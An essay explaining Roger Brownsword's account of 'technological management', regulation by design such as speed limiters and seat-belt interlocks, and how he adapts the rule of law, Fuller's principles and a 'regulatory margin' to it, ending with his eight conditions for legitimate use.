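# Roger Brownsword on the Rule of Law and Technological Measures

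## How technological measures differ from legal rules

The rule of law is a political ideal. Its basic demand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), is that people in authority act within a framework of settled public norms and not on their own preferences. Lawyers and philosophers developed the ideal with statutes, regulations and judgments in mind. These rules tell people what they must or may do, and people can obey or break them. But a government or a company can also control conduct by designing things so that the unwanted act is impossible. For example, a car that cannot exceed the speed limit serves the same purpose as the legal limit, but gives the driver no choice about whether to comply.

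Roger Brownsword is a legal scholar with part-time chairs at King's College London and Bournemouth University, and a founding general editor of the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*. Bournemouth University's profile, *Roger Brownsword*, lists among his books *Rights, Regulation, and the Technological Revolution* (2008) and *Law 3.0* (2020). In much of his work, he asks what happens to the rule of law when power is exercised through design. He took up the subject in a 2011 article, *Lost in Translation: Legality, Regulatory Margins, and Technological Management*. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) asked whether the rule of law can apply at all where design has replaced rules.

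### What technological management is

In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) calls control by design "technological management". It means that a regulator designs products, processes or places, and in future perhaps people, so that something is no longer possible. A regulator here is anyone who sets out to control conduct, whether a ministry or a supermarket, and a regulatee is anyone subject to that control.

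Design can make an act impossible, as when a car will not move until the driver fastens the seat belt. It can also remove the person who might have broken a rule or been harmed by the breach. Brownsword's example is a ban on drivers' phone calls, which applies to nobody once vehicles drive themselves.

Rules are normative measures because they prescribe what people ought to do but leave them able to disobey. Technological management is non-normative because it fixes what people can do. Ződi and Bódig (2025), legal theorists broadly sympathetic to Brownsword, likewise hold in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* that guidance is normative only while non-compliance remains a practicable option. Someone under a rule can weigh it and then comply, argue, or risk breaking it, whereas someone facing a locked gate has no such choice.

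In *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, Brownsword (2025) describes code as a kind of governance distinct from law, which governs by rules. Both belong to what he calls the regulatory environment, meaning all the rules and technological measures that together steer conduct in a given setting. An airport, for example, has rules about parking, smoking and unattended bags, but it also has a physical track from check-in through security to the gate, which passengers have to follow if they want to board. The idea that design regulates owes a great deal to the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) compared the constraints of software and hardware to those of physical architecture. According to Ződi and Bódig, Brownsword extended Lessig's insight from the internet to technology throughout social life.

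### From a warning to a limiter

Brownsword divides the move from rules to design into five steps. Speeding is a convenient example because he also borrows an account of speed control from the criminologist Pat O'Malley. Suppose a transport ministry is worried about fast driving.

1. The regulator holds a view about whether people should, may or must not do something. The ministry thinks that nobody should drive above a certain speed.
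2. The regulator could put that view into a rule. Here the rule would be an ordinary speed limit.
3. The regulator instead uses design, or directs or encourages others to use it. The ministry has manufacturers fit a device that caps the car's speed.
4. The regulator intends the design to translate the original view into practice, so that people do what the rule would have required of them.
5. Regulatees then find themselves in surroundings that signal only what they can and cannot do. The driver presses the pedal and the car goes no faster. Whether one ought to go faster does not come up.

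The scheme covers design that somebody chose for its effect on conduct. A pothole also slows traffic, but it falls outside the scheme because it does not reflect a regulator's view. Brownsword concedes that the five steps are highly schematic. Regulators vary considerably in how openly they follow the steps, and in how much debate there is over the original view or the choice of design.

O'Malley describes in-car speed controls of increasing strength. In the mildest version, a device warns drivers that they are over the limit. In a more aggressive one, the car reports drivers who ignore the warning to a central registry, with data on how far over the limit they were at each moment and for what distance. A court might treat these details as aggravating the offence. In the last version, remote control of the brakes or accelerator keeps the car within the limit or disables it. O'Malley calls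 this last step the leap "from perfect detection to perfect prevention", and Brownsword locates technological management at this point.

Comparing the stages with the five steps makes the reason clearer. The warning stays at the second step because it only reminds the driver of the speed limit. The registry looks far more intrusive and may deter almost everyone from speeding, but it also leaves the regulator at the second step, with a better-enforced rule. A driver taking an injured passenger to hospital can still decide to break the limit and answer for it afterwards. The limiter removes that choice. Rules rely on penalties or compensation after the event, whereas technological management works entirely beforehand, by restricting what Brownsword calls people's "practical (not the paper) options".

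A measure's place on the spectrum from soft to hard does not depend on how severe or unpleasant it is. Cameras backed by prison sentences would be soft in this sense, while a gentle cap on the accelerator would be hard.

Real measures can be difficult to place. Brownsword puts a 2019 European Union proposal to fit all new cars with devices that keep them within speed limits at the hard end. By his own test, it belongs there only if drivers cannot switch off or override the device. After an unauthorised drone closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018, some people called for a wider no-fly zone and others for technology that would make flying near an airport impossible in practice. Brownsword treats the drone case as one of technology assisting a rule-based system, though a boundary written into the drone's software (a geofence) would surely be technological management if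 no pilot could defeat it. In *Law 3.0*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, he describes geofencing only as making it "more difficult" for drones to get near. Ződi and Bódig include measures that make violations unfeasibly difficult as well as those that rule them out. That seems sensible, but it makes the boundary a matter of degree.

Whether a measure counts as technological management also depends on who controls the setting. Brownsword borrows the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt's example of a home that blocks the washing machine for the rest of the day once energy use passes a threshold. This is technological management if a legislator or government agency imposed the threshold, but if the householder programmed it, the householder has kept the choice and the technology merely assists. Likewise, a driver who sets a speed limiter before joining a motorway has kept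 the choice.

Effective technological measures have not always won acceptance. In the 1970s the US Department of Transportation estimated that an interlock immobilising cars whose occupants had not fastened their seat belts would save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries. Congress still turned against it. Brownsword cites Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who studied the episode and found that Congress in 1974 saw the private car as a private space. The episode shows that regulators who can make a rule unbreakable still have to persuade people that they should. It does not show that legislators objected to regulating through design as such, since a dislike of paternalism would also count against a compulsory seat-belt law.

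### Officials, machines and private firms

Much of the technology that governments use changes how officials work without changing the options of the people they regulate. Brownsword therefore distinguishes three arrangements, which Ződi and Bódig take from his 2022 book *Rethinking Law, Regulation, and Technology*: humans govern by rules with help from technology; machines apply the rules; and technological management proper. For speeding, the first would be a police officer who studies a camera image and decides whether to prosecute. The second would be a system that reads the number plate, compares the speed with the limit and issues the fine without an officer. The third would be a speed limiter that prevents the car from exceeding the limit.

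The first two arrangements give the driver the same rule and the same choice, and differ in who or what responds to a breach. Automation can be troubling, but for different reasons. Brownsword therefore treats the two as separate debates, one about how far a community will accept removing humans from governing, the other about how far it will let regulators use design to prevent non-conforming conduct. A single device can raise both questions. A limiter that calculated a safe speed from traffic and weather would apply a standard without an official and leave the driver no choice about complying.

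Private bodies do much of this technological management. Brownsword mentions companies that protect their intellectual property with technical locks, supermarkets that protect their merchandise and trolleys, and the Amazon Go shops, where customers must accept a technologically managed environment to buy anything. States also work through private firms. In the third of the five steps, the regulator may direct or encourage others to use the technology. Brownsword cites the EU's copyright directive, which relies on copyright holders and online services to cooperate over tools that recognise protected content.

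A car-hire company could fit speed limiters to its fleet without a legislature's approval, and its customers would be as unable to speed as if parliament had required the limiters. Brownsword therefore wants lawyers to record, for any measure, whether its source is public or private and whether it is a rule or a technology. For technological measures, he also wants them to record how hard the measure is and whether it sits outside people or, like an implant, inside them. Lawyers can draw on centuries of thought about rules but very little about technological measures. Brownsword quotes Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, who sees no comparable body of theory on the principles by which technologies govern people, although technologies rival constitutions in their power to order society.

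### The rule of law as a compact

Some theorists confine the rule of law to the form of laws and the procedures for applying them, while others include human rights or democracy. Brownsword starts from the spirit that these rival conceptions share, which is opposition to arbitrary governance and irresponsible citizenship. He therefore describes the rule of law as a compact. Those who make, interpret, apply and enforce the law act only as their authorising rules allow, and citizens respect the resulting laws and decisions provided that officials have followed those rules. Officials are citizens too, so the second obligation also applies to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that the ideal requires citizens to respect legal norms even when they disagree with them.

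With an ordinary speed limit, the ministry needs legal authority to set the limit, and drivers keep to it or accept the penalty. If a limiter is fitted in the car, the requirement of legal authority largely still applies, because someone still decides on the cap and one can still ask who gave them that power and where it ends. The drivers' obligation is harder to state, because a driver who cannot speed does not show respect for anything by driving slowly. Brownsword accepts that citizens have less opportunity for non-compliance but holds that they should still respect the constraints, which most naturally means that they should not tamper with the device.

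Brownsword believes that the compact should extend to technological management, for two reasons. First, technological management appeals to regulators because it promises to work better than rules, but that promise gives people no reason to accept it. Second, lawyers are used to looking for dangerous power in brute force and coercive rules, while power that narrows people's practical options may be less obvious and just as dangerous. Drivers know the state has acted when they are fined, but they may never find out that someone decided to limit their car's top speed slightly.

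### Fuller's eight principles

Opposition to arbitrary power is a broad idea, and lawyers usually give it content with a list of more specific requirements. The best-known list comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whose book *The Morality of Law* appeared in 1964. In the order that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, Fuller's principles require that rules be:

- general: they apply to classes of people and acts, and do not single out individuals;
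- public: people can find out what the rules are;
- prospective: they govern conduct that comes after them, so that nobody answers for breaking a rule that did not yet exist;
- coherent: they do not make contradictory demands;
- clear: people, or at least their professional advisers, can tell what the rules require;
- stable: they do not change so often that nobody can plan around them;
- practicable: they ask only for what people are able to do;
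- congruent with official action: officials apply the rules as declared.

Fuller described law as the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules, and each item on the list is a way that enterprise can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the eight principles concern one legal form, the enacted general rule, a point readers of Fuller often miss. Fuller thought that some tasks of government might call for other forms, such as what he called managerial direction.

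Fuller's list also presupposes that rules work by guiding people who learn of them, understand them and then decide what to do, and by instructing officials on how to respond to disobedience. Without that understanding and the possibility of disobedience, several of the principles lose their obvious point. A secret speed limit fails as a rule because no driver can follow it, but a secret speed limiter slows a car just as well as an announced one. Clarity matters much less to a driver whose accelerator has stopped responding than to one who has to interpret a sign. On practicability, Fuller was worried about rules that demand the impossible, whereas a limiter makes the required conduct the only conduct available. Brownsword's later proposals try to carry the spirit of the principles over to technological measures. Read literally, however, the principles are instructions for people who write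 and apply rules, and a regulator who has stopped doing either could satisfy most of them without effort.

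## The 2011 argument for a regulatory margin

In *Lost in Translation*, Brownsword proposed that when a regulator turns from rules to measures that leave people no choice, the community should have room to deliberate about that move and review it. He called this safeguard a "regulatory margin".

The article appeared in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Complete Volume 26, Symposium 2011* (2011), alongside papers on privacy by design and digital locks. Laurence Diver (2022) traces the argument's main steps in *Digisprudence*, a book about how software can regulate people legitimately. Brownsword describes the kind of community he wants to protect, proposes the margin, then argues that such a community suffers when choice disappears, and connects the proposal to legality, the standards that governing through law must meet.

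### Three ways of addressing people

The proposal builds on a distinction in Brownsword (2009), *Regulating brain imaging*, between three "registers", or ways for a regulator to signal what it wants. In the moral register, the regulator tells people that an act is right or wrong. In the prudential register, it tells them that the act is or is not in their own interests. The third register, technological management, leaves people to reason only about what they can do. For example, a regulator could put up a sign outside a school asking drivers to slow down because children cross there (moral), post the fine for speeding (prudential), or have cars fitted with speed limiters (technological management).

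Brownsword calls the mix of these signals in a given setting the complexion of the regulatory environment. The mix can change even when the rule does not. Under O'Malley's registry, for example, drivers face the same speed limit but know that they will be caught if they break it. *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (Brownsword 2006) illustrates the effect with Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. Moral reasons matter most to someone who could get away with doing wrong. If detection is certain, most people do the right thing mainly because they fear punishment, rather than for moral reasons.

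One could object that many people already obey the law out of fear, so better detection only extends what the criminal law has always done. Brownsword replies that moral reasons have some room when the risk of punishment is low, but almost none when it is overwhelming. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that strong incentives displace moral motives. A driver who slows down to protect children can still do so for that reason after a camera is installed, though the camera makes it harder for anyone, perhaps including the driver, to tell which motive is at work.

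### What the translation loses

In Diver's summary of the 2011 definition, a moral community rests on publicly proclaimed principles that its members can help to review and have to act on. In the 2006 paper, Brownsword says that citizens have two chances to shape the moral character of their community, first when they have a say in what the rules are and then when they decide whether to comply.

This background helps explain the title's metaphor. When a ministry translates a speed limit into a speed limiter, it can preserve the content of the rule, since nobody drives faster than the limit allowed. But the ministry no longer gives drivers a reason to slow down that they can accept or reject. This loss occurs even if the device has no fault, and a limiter that always works removes the choice more completely than one that sometimes fails.

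According to Diver, Brownsword argued in both 2005 and 2011 that people who have fewer occasions for moral judgement become less sensitive to social norms, and that moral community then breaks down. In a 2004 essay, Brownsword suggested that the concept of morality itself might disappear if technology made it impossible to violate anyone's rights.

A single limiter could hardly have this effect. A driver with a limiter still decides whether to let others merge, whether to drive after drinking and whether to stop at an accident. The prediction is more credible when many measures accumulate across work, travel, shopping and home life, and a regulator who approves them one at a time could easily miss the harm. The prediction therefore gives a community a reason to watch the overall mix, but only a weak reason to reject any particular device.

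### Why doing right requires a chance to do wrong

Brownsword had been working on the underlying problem for several years. His *Code, control, and choice* (2005) compares two imaginary communities. The East Coast resembles a modern society, with its mixture of law, social pressure and markets. On the West Coast, regulators control every risk through design. To make the comparison as favourable to technology as possible, he assumed that the West Coast regulators always meant well and would build in whatever moral code the person choosing between the coasts preferred.

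Brownsword still could not choose the West Coast, although he admitted that turning down guaranteed compliance seemed perverse. Looking back in 2006, he wondered whether he had simply not believed that regulators would always behave like saints. But he was still reluctant when he tried to take that assumption seriously.

In the 2006 paper, Brownsword looks for the reason in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. The state conditions Alex, a violent teenager, so that he can no longer bear to hurt anyone. The prison chaplain objects that Alex no longer does wrong but can no longer make moral choices either, and thinks it better to choose wrong than to be made to do right. Brownsword finds this too strong, because people need to be alive and reasonably safe before they can lead a moral life. He defends the more modest view that it is better to choose to do right, for the right reason,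 than to do right through conditioning. Even this view requires that people be able to do wrong, because someone who could not have attacked a stranger does not show respect for the stranger by walking past.

According to Brownsword, a moral life involves choice at three levels. People choose to aspire to such a life, take part in setting its standards, and choose to follow those standards when other considerations weigh against doing so. The West Coast approach removes all three choices, and Brownsword says one might speak here of a denial of human dignity.

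The importance of these choices is harder to justify. If moral choice is valuable only because it helps people live together safely, a community should give it up whenever technology serves that purpose better. If it is valuable in itself, its defenders may be expressing a cultural preference that others need not share. Brownsword tries to escape this dilemma with an argument from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that anyone who acts for purposes is rationally bound to respect others who do the same. Acting morally would then be part of being rational. Brownsword concedes that the argument is complex and contested.

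Brownsword also has a reason that does not depend on Gewirth. Nobody is morally omniscient, so people have to rely on judgements made in good faith, and a device may stop someone from doing what they sincerely believe is their duty. This seems the stronger ground for caution, because it can appeal to people with very different moral theories. It is strong where people reasonably disagree, as they do about assisted dying, but weak in the case of Alex's assaults.

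Brownsword also considers whether neuroscience or genetics might show that nobody ever makes a real choice. He leaves the philosophical question open, but points out that such a discovery would be just as awkward for the West Coast, whose regulators believe they have freely chosen the right design. His reply prevents the objection from favouring technology, but does not show that the choices he wants to protect are real.

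### What potential victims stand to gain

Alex's potential victims could answer the chaplain that they stand to lose their lives or their health, whereas prevention would deprive Alex only of the opportunity to hurt them. Brownsword takes this argument seriously. He says that no punishment can make up for a death, and that people who live in fear of violence cannot pursue their own plans. He imagines that Alex reforms and then becomes the first victim of another young man who has not reformed.

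In the same paper, he tests two compromises. One would use technology only to detect offences and bring offenders to court. Alex could commit any crime, but he would always be caught. Brownsword finds three faults with this plan. Certain detection replaces moral motives with fear, as with the speeding registry. The plan also gives Alex the same choice, to obey or be punished, whether he is considering minor mischief or murder. And it keeps giving him that choice however often he reoffends.

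The other compromise would allow regulators to design out the acts that most seriously threaten people's basic interests. Surveillance for lesser offences could not be unduly intrusive, and offenders would receive corrective treatment only with their informed consent. This protects potential victims much better. Brownsword thinks the most serious objection is that this compromise removes moral choice where the reasons for respecting other people are most compelling, and leaves people to exercise virtue in minor matters. He briefly considers the reverse, in which technology would prevent minor nuisance and moral choice would govern serious crime, but doubts that many people would find it sensible.

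He then asks whether it would help to protect the victim and leave the attacker free. If everyone wore a light, permanent flak jacket, hitting someone would feel like hitting a brick wall, but Alex could still choose to attack. Brownsword suspects that critics would still object that an attack that cannot hurt anyone is wrongdoing only in a weakened sense, and that people would not learn to do right unless they could do real harm.

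That objection is too broad, because it would also count against strong locks on the ground that they hinder burglars' moral development. Someone who stabs at a person in body armour has still tried to kill them, and the criminal law punishes attempts. The objection would also require potential victims to accept injury or death for the sake of someone else's moral development, which few of them would agree to. The victims' reply therefore defeats any general rule against preventing serious violence by design. It has less force where the harm is minor or where people disagree about whether the act is wrong, and it does not address the worry about many measures accumulating.

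Brownsword ended the 2006 paper without choosing between the coasts or finding a stable position between them. The regulatory margin can be seen as a way around this problem. If theory cannot settle how far a community should go, the community can at least decide for itself, knowing what it is giving up.

### How the margin would work

In the 2011 article, as Diver quotes it, the margin exists to facilitate "deliberation about, and review of, changes to the complexion of the regulatory environment". Deliberation therefore covers more than whether a device is safe or effective. With the speed limiter, people would also discuss whether drivers should stop deciding for themselves how fast to go, and what this would add to earlier changes. Regulators and regulatees would deliberate together, since a moral community includes its members in reviewing its principles.

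The link to legality comes from Fuller, who saw law as a reciprocal relationship between government and citizens. A government that relies on rules needs people to understand and follow them, so it has a practical reason to make rules that people can follow and will accept. That reason largely disappears with a speed limiter, which works without the driver's cooperation. According to Diver, Brownsword's margin restores some of the reciprocity by giving people a part in legitimating the technology. They have their influence when the community chooses the design, because they will have little once the technology is operating.

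This can make up for only part of what the translation loses. Citizens can debate a limiter as thoroughly as a speed limit, so they can keep their say in setting the standard, but they lose the choice whether to comply. The margin replaces each driver's decision on the road with one that the community makes for everybody, including the people who voted against it.

The formula also does not specify which body would hold the deliberation, whether a negative verdict would stop the measure or merely embarrass the regulator, or how large a change must be to count. Read literally, "changes to the complexion" would include the registry that makes detection certain, yet Diver describes the margin as applying to moves towards measures that leave no scope for choice. The formula does not cover how a car-hire company's customers would take part in its decision to fit limiters, since Brownsword was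 then writing mainly about state regulators. Diver adds that the proposal does not address how programmers produce the code.

Deliberation might also fail to produce an answer. In the abstract of another paper, *Regulating the Life Sciences, Pluralism, and the Limits of Deliberative Democracy*, Brownsword says that deliberative democracy suits disagreements about self-interest or about how to interpret shared values. He is less confident about it when people dispute the basic values themselves. In the hardest cases, regulators can appeal only to a shared aspiration to build a moral community. But someone who judges a limiter entirely by the number of deaths it prevents may not think the lost choice matters. For that person, the appeal assumes what is in dispute, so the margin works best among people who already care about what it protects.

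### Approval before deployment

Brownsword was more specific about timing in a 2015 article, *In the year 2061*. According to Diver, the article argues that the community must approve technological management before regulators introduce it. Otherwise, a measure without legitimate backing could take effect and close the gaps in enforcement that make civil disobedience possible.

Civil disobedience usually means breaking a law openly, as a protest, and accepting the penalty, so it is possible only if the law can be broken. In a passage that Brownsword quoted in 2006, Lessig wrote of control by code that "in the well implemented system, there is no civil disobedience". The American civil rights movement shows what a community could lose. In 1955, Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, and her arrest led to a boycott of the city's buses. If automatic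 gates had sorted passengers by race as they boarded, she could not have disobeyed in this way. People could still have boycotted the buses or marched against the gates, but one person could not have exposed the unjust rule by breaking it in public.

Tampering with a device is a partial substitute, but it often requires technical skill and tends to happen in secret. It also breaches the duty not to interfere that Brownsword places on citizens under the rule of law.

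Approval in advance does not fully solve this problem. A majority can approve an unjust design, and people who come of age later will inherit a measure they never discussed and cannot break. The word "review" in the 2011 formula is therefore as important as the later insistence on prior approval. A community would have to reconsider the measure at intervals, partly because disobedience would no longer force it to do so.

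### The seat-belt interlock as a test

The seat-belt interlock illustrates what the margin would require in practice. Congress turned against the device in 1974, despite an official estimate of 7,000 lives saved a year. The application that follows extrapolates from Brownsword's general account and is not his own analysis of the case.

The Department of Transportation would first have had to describe how the interlock changed the mix of signals. A safety campaign encourages drivers to wear a belt in their own interests, whereas an interlock makes wearing one a condition of driving. Because a belt mainly protects its wearer, the change is chiefly from appealing to drivers' self-interest to removing their choice. Drivers would have lost few opportunities to act well towards others, apart from making sure that their passengers wore belts. By Brownsword's standards, this use of technology was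 fairly easy to justify.

The department would then have had to compare the device with measures that left people a choice, such as a louder warning or a compulsory-belt law with fines. The relevant figure is how many more lives the interlock would save than the best of these alternatives. If a well-enforced belt law could have saved 4,000 of the 7,000, for instance, the case for removing the choice would rest on the other 3,000, though it could still be very strong.

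Drivers, manufacturers and doctors who treated crash victims would all have needed a say before the first cars were fitted with the interlock. They would have had to consider what should happen if a sensor failed or someone had to escape from danger. An emergency override would have met that concern, but one that anyone could use at any time would have turned the interlock back into a reminder. The department would also have had to set a date for reviewing the decision against crash records.

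Deliberation takes time, and on the official estimate about 19 people died each day for lack of the interlock. A year of deliberation would have meant about 7,000 deaths. A defender of the margin has to show that the discussion is worth such a delay, or allow urgent measures to start provisionally, which would weaken the requirement of prior approval.

The idea of the car as a private space, which Mashaw and Harfst found behind Congress's refusal, has little to do with moral community. A margin would have let people object on that ground, and a binding verdict could have upheld the objection despite the deaths. The interlock is also a mild test of the conflict between choice and safety, because the belts would have protected largely the same people who would have lost the choice. A speed limiter takes the choice from drivers, but much of the benefit goes to pedestrians and other road users,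 who would have good reason to ask why drivers should have an equal say.

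## Conditions for legitimate technological management

Under the 2011 proposal, a community would debate a move from rules to design, but it would still need to know what would make the move acceptable. Brownsword addressed this in his 2016 article on technological management and the rule of law through four questions. Is governing solely by what works compatible with the rule of law? Could compliance with the rule of law be the test of whether a regulator has abused its power? Does the spirit of Fuller's principles apply to technological measures? And what further conditions might a moral community add to the compact between regulators and regulatees?

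The compact already suggests that regulators abuse their power if they use design without authority or beyond the limits of their authority, which would answer the first two questions. The other two need more detailed answers.

### Fuller's principles without rules

Diver reviews Brownsword's treatment of all eight principles, several of which apply to technological measures with little change. Just as officials must apply rules as declared, a device must do what the regulator said it would. If the ministry announces a cap of 70 miles per hour, the limiter should not cut in at 65. Regulators should tell people clearly that a device will restrict them. They should also avoid changing the software often, because confused users could breach the system's terms and incur unfair penalties. A system should be consistent in what it allows, and if it wrongly lets someone do a prohibited act, that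 person should get the benefit of the doubt. Brownsword sees no new danger of retrospective punishment. An operator can delete records or rewrite contract terms after the event, but most changes to a device affect only what people do next.

The principle of publicity changes much more. Where there are no rules to publish, Brownsword requires regulators to be open about the proposal to use design and to give people "a fair opportunity to participate" in deciding whether to authorise it. This goes beyond Fuller's principle, which a government could satisfy by publishing a statute without consulting anyone. It is weaker in another respect because, as Diver points out, the openness concerns the regulator's intentions and not the technology itself. Drivers might know why their cars have limiters without anyone outside the manufacturer knowing how the software sets the cap.

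A speed limiter almost reverses Fuller's requirement that compliance be possible, because it makes the forbidden act impossible. Brownsword therefore considers how legal systems treat people who attempt crimes that could never have succeeded. A driver who floors the accelerator in a limited car may have intended to speed, but has not done so. Diver sets this discussion aside because it concerns the driver's state of mind and not the legitimacy of the device. Fuller's worry about impossible demands could still apply where a device prevents someone from meeting a different legal duty, for instance if an immobilised car blocks a road that the police have ordered the driver to clear.

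Profiling can weaken generality, since a system that adapts to individuals could in effect have a separate rule for each person. A speed limiter, for example, could set each driver's top speed according to their accident record. The formula might still be general, but drivers would find it hard to tell whether the system had treated them alike.

Brownsword turns a list about the form of rules into one mainly about how regulators decide to use technology. Diver finds this sensible for large public bodies but less plausible for small firms that make cheap digital products and have little incentive to consult anyone. The principles also place few limits on what a measure does. A ministry could consult widely, announce its device clearly and operate it as promised, and the device could still do serious harm.

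### Three responsibilities in order of rank

In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword complains that regulators weigh rights, interests and policies against each other with no settled order of importance. He proposes three responsibilities in strict order of priority. Regulators must first protect the preconditions of human social life, which he calls the commons. Next they must respect the fundamental values of their own community. Finally, they must seek an acceptable balance between legitimate interests.

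Two of the three parts of the commons are the conditions people need to exist and the conditions they need for agency. The first include food, water, shelter and protection against disease and assault. The second allow people to choose their own ends, work out how to pursue them, follow rules and form an identity. To illustrate the difference, Brownsword contrasts Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*, which imagines a threat to human existence, with George Orwell's *1984*, in which people survive but cannot direct their own lives.

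The third part is moral agency. Brownsword borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines an ancient Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens hardly notice them. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they cannot explain why their actions are good. Brownsword does not regard them as moral beings.

Brownsword argues that the commons should come first because people disagree about what to pursue, but they all need to be alive and able to choose before they can pursue anything. This is convincing for something like a habitable climate, which nobody can secure for themselves alone. It is less convincing for freedom, because a dictator can value his own agency while destroying everyone else's. His reply depends on agents who "reason impartially", and the dictator may not accept that premise.

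The second responsibility varies between communities. Many states express their basic values as human rights and dignity, but some take dignity to mean individual autonomy and others take it to limit what people may do with human life, for example by ruling out trade in it. A community might also see government by rules and human officials as part of its identity. Brownsword suggests that some business communities might reject self-enforcing blockchain contracts because guaranteed performance leaves less room for trust.

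The third responsibility covers ordinary political compromise, such as deciding how far internet companies should be liable for illegal material their users post. Strict liability might stop useful services from growing, while complete immunity might shelter criminals. Most legal systems protect the companies until they know about the material.

In the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, Brownsword turned the three responsibilities into a "triple license" that any technological measure must satisfy. A speed limiter, for example, would need a global commons licence, a community licence and a social licence. The first would depend on whether the limiter and other measures together left enough room for agency. The second might be difficult to obtain in a country that regards the car as a private space. For the third, regulators would have to reach a reasonable accommodation between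 people's views on matters such as safety and cost. Public support could not make up for failing the first test. The licence is a metaphor, and no authority issues it. In *Law, technology, and society*, Brownsword (2020) made the triple licence part of a programme for lawyers that also included bringing technological measures under a revised idea of the rule of law.

### The eight conditions

The 2019 article contains eight conditions for that revised rule of law. Brownsword offers them as worth serious consideration, not as a finished model.

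The first condition is that technological management must not compromise the commons. This applies to every community and to both private and public regulators. A climate-engineering scheme that ruined harvests would breach this condition. So might many devices that are harmless individually but together leave people with very little to decide.

Second, the measure must fit the values that define the particular community. Brownsword's examples for communities committed to human rights and dignity mostly concern AI and robots. People might have a right to know whether they are dealing with a robot, to receive care from humans instead of machines that only appear to care, and to hear bad news from another person. He cites the family of Ernest Quintana, a patient in a Californian hospital, who were shocked when a doctor on a robot's screen told Quintana that he would soon die. A human did deliver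 that news, so the family's shock suggests that people may also want the human to be in the room.

Another possible right is to appeal to a human against a decision that triggers technological management. Suppose a shop's system wrongly identifies a customer as a thief and its doors no longer open for them. In a community that recognised this right, the shop would breach the condition if the customer could not ask a person to reconsider. European data protection law already generally prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and provides for human involvement where the prohibition does not apply. Brownsword doubts that human review will always make much practical difference.

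He also suggests that a community might commit to keeping both human officials and rules for the most serious crimes. Officials could then apply rules flexibly where the penalties are severe, and people could still make moral choices in an important area of life. The community would breach this commitment if it replaced judges with software in murder trials, or replaced the law against murder with a technology that made murder impossible. Brownsword (2024) explains in *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* that the choice is difficult because much of people's discontent with law comes from its dependence on humans, yet they remain attached to its human character.

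The third condition requires a transparent and inclusive public debate, which develops the earlier idea of a regulatory margin. Brownsword now specifies more fully that people should discuss whether the benefits justify the risks, who will bear each, and how to compensate those who lose out. The result is acceptable, even if some people think it less than ideal, unless it is so unreasonable that no rational regulator could adopt it in good faith. This is a low standard. A ministry would breach the condition if it consulted car manufacturers about limiters but ignored pedestrians and disabled drivers.

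After debating driverless cars, a community might require a human override so that passengers could take control in an emergency, or when the car faced a moral choice such as whether to hit one person to avoid several. An override would also bring back some of the human error that automation removes, so the community would have to decide which risk it preferred. It might also insist that technological measures be reversible, especially if regulators tried to control behaviour by altering people's genes.

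Fourth, regulators must keep to the limits the community has agreed. If people accepted limiters on the understanding that the devices would not record journeys, a ministry that later used them to track drivers would be abusing its power, even if tracking helped the police.

The fifth condition is accountability. When something goes wrong, people must be able to find out who is responsible and get a meaningful account. A driver injured by a faulty limiter would get no such account if the ministry blamed the manufacturer and the manufacturer blamed its software supplier. After Joshua Brown died while driving a Tesla in autopilot mode, the company stressed its cars' safety record and the need for drivers to stay alert. The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes insurers compensate victims first and lets them claim against others afterwards. This gives victims a clear way to get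 compensation but does not by itself explain what went wrong.

Brownsword's sixth condition addresses the risk that regulators will gradually use design to restrict more than they would by law. A measure should prohibit or require no more than its shadow rule, the rule that the regulator could have issued instead. A limiter that held cars to 60 where the law would have allowed 70 would clearly breach this condition. The condition is harder to apply to excuses. If a court would excuse a driver for speeding to hospital with an injured passenger, a limiter with no override restricts more than the law does in practice, even if the speed limit is the same. A strict reading of the condition would rule out many simple devices, but a loose one would let regulators remove the exceptions that make a rule tolerable.

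Seventh, regulators must not trick or trap people. They must give notice that technological management is in use. If people can normally assume that whatever the system lets them do is lawful, regulators should not punish them for relying on that assumption in good faith. A transport company would breach this condition if its gates accepted a ticket and an inspector then fined the passenger for using the wrong one. The assumption is much less safe where rules and devices operate together, because theft is still unlawful when a door is left unlocked.

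The last condition requires public scrutiny of private uses of technological management, which must meet the same general principles. Otherwise a government could avoid the first seven conditions by encouraging companies to do what it could not do itself. A car-hire firm that secretly fitted limiters would breach this condition as well as the requirement of notice. Brownsword asks only for "a measure of" scrutiny and does not say how much a small firm should face compared with a company that controls a service used by millions.

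### When parts of the commons conflict

The ranking works well when a higher responsibility conflicts with a lower one. A company's interest in cheaper customer service cannot justify violating human dignity in a community built on it, and no local tradition can justify making the planet uninhabitable. But the ranking does not cover conflicts within the commons, which Brownsword concedes can arise. If rules cannot protect the climate, he says, engineering it might be the answer, but a failed attempt could make matters worse. He also accepts that an effective measure to protect human existence might damage the conditions for self-development and moral agency, because both require people to act freely.

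A government could meet a climate target by making homes, cars and shops block anything that exceeded a person's carbon allowance. This would protect the conditions of existence but remove many everyday choices. If protecting these conditions always comes first, regulators could defend almost any restriction as a means of survival, and the West Coast that Brownsword could not bring himself to choose would become acceptable. Otherwise, regulators have to weigh existence against agency, which brings back the balancing he wanted to constrain.

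In discussing privacy, Brownsword says that people may not compromise a condition of the commons except to protect "some more important condition", which implies that the conditions are ranked. But he does not set out the ranking. Elsewhere he says that deciding whether a matter concerns existence or agency is not a high priority, so long as it is part of the commons. That is reasonable when the commons conflicts with private profit, but when existence and agency conflict with each other, regulators need to make that distinction.

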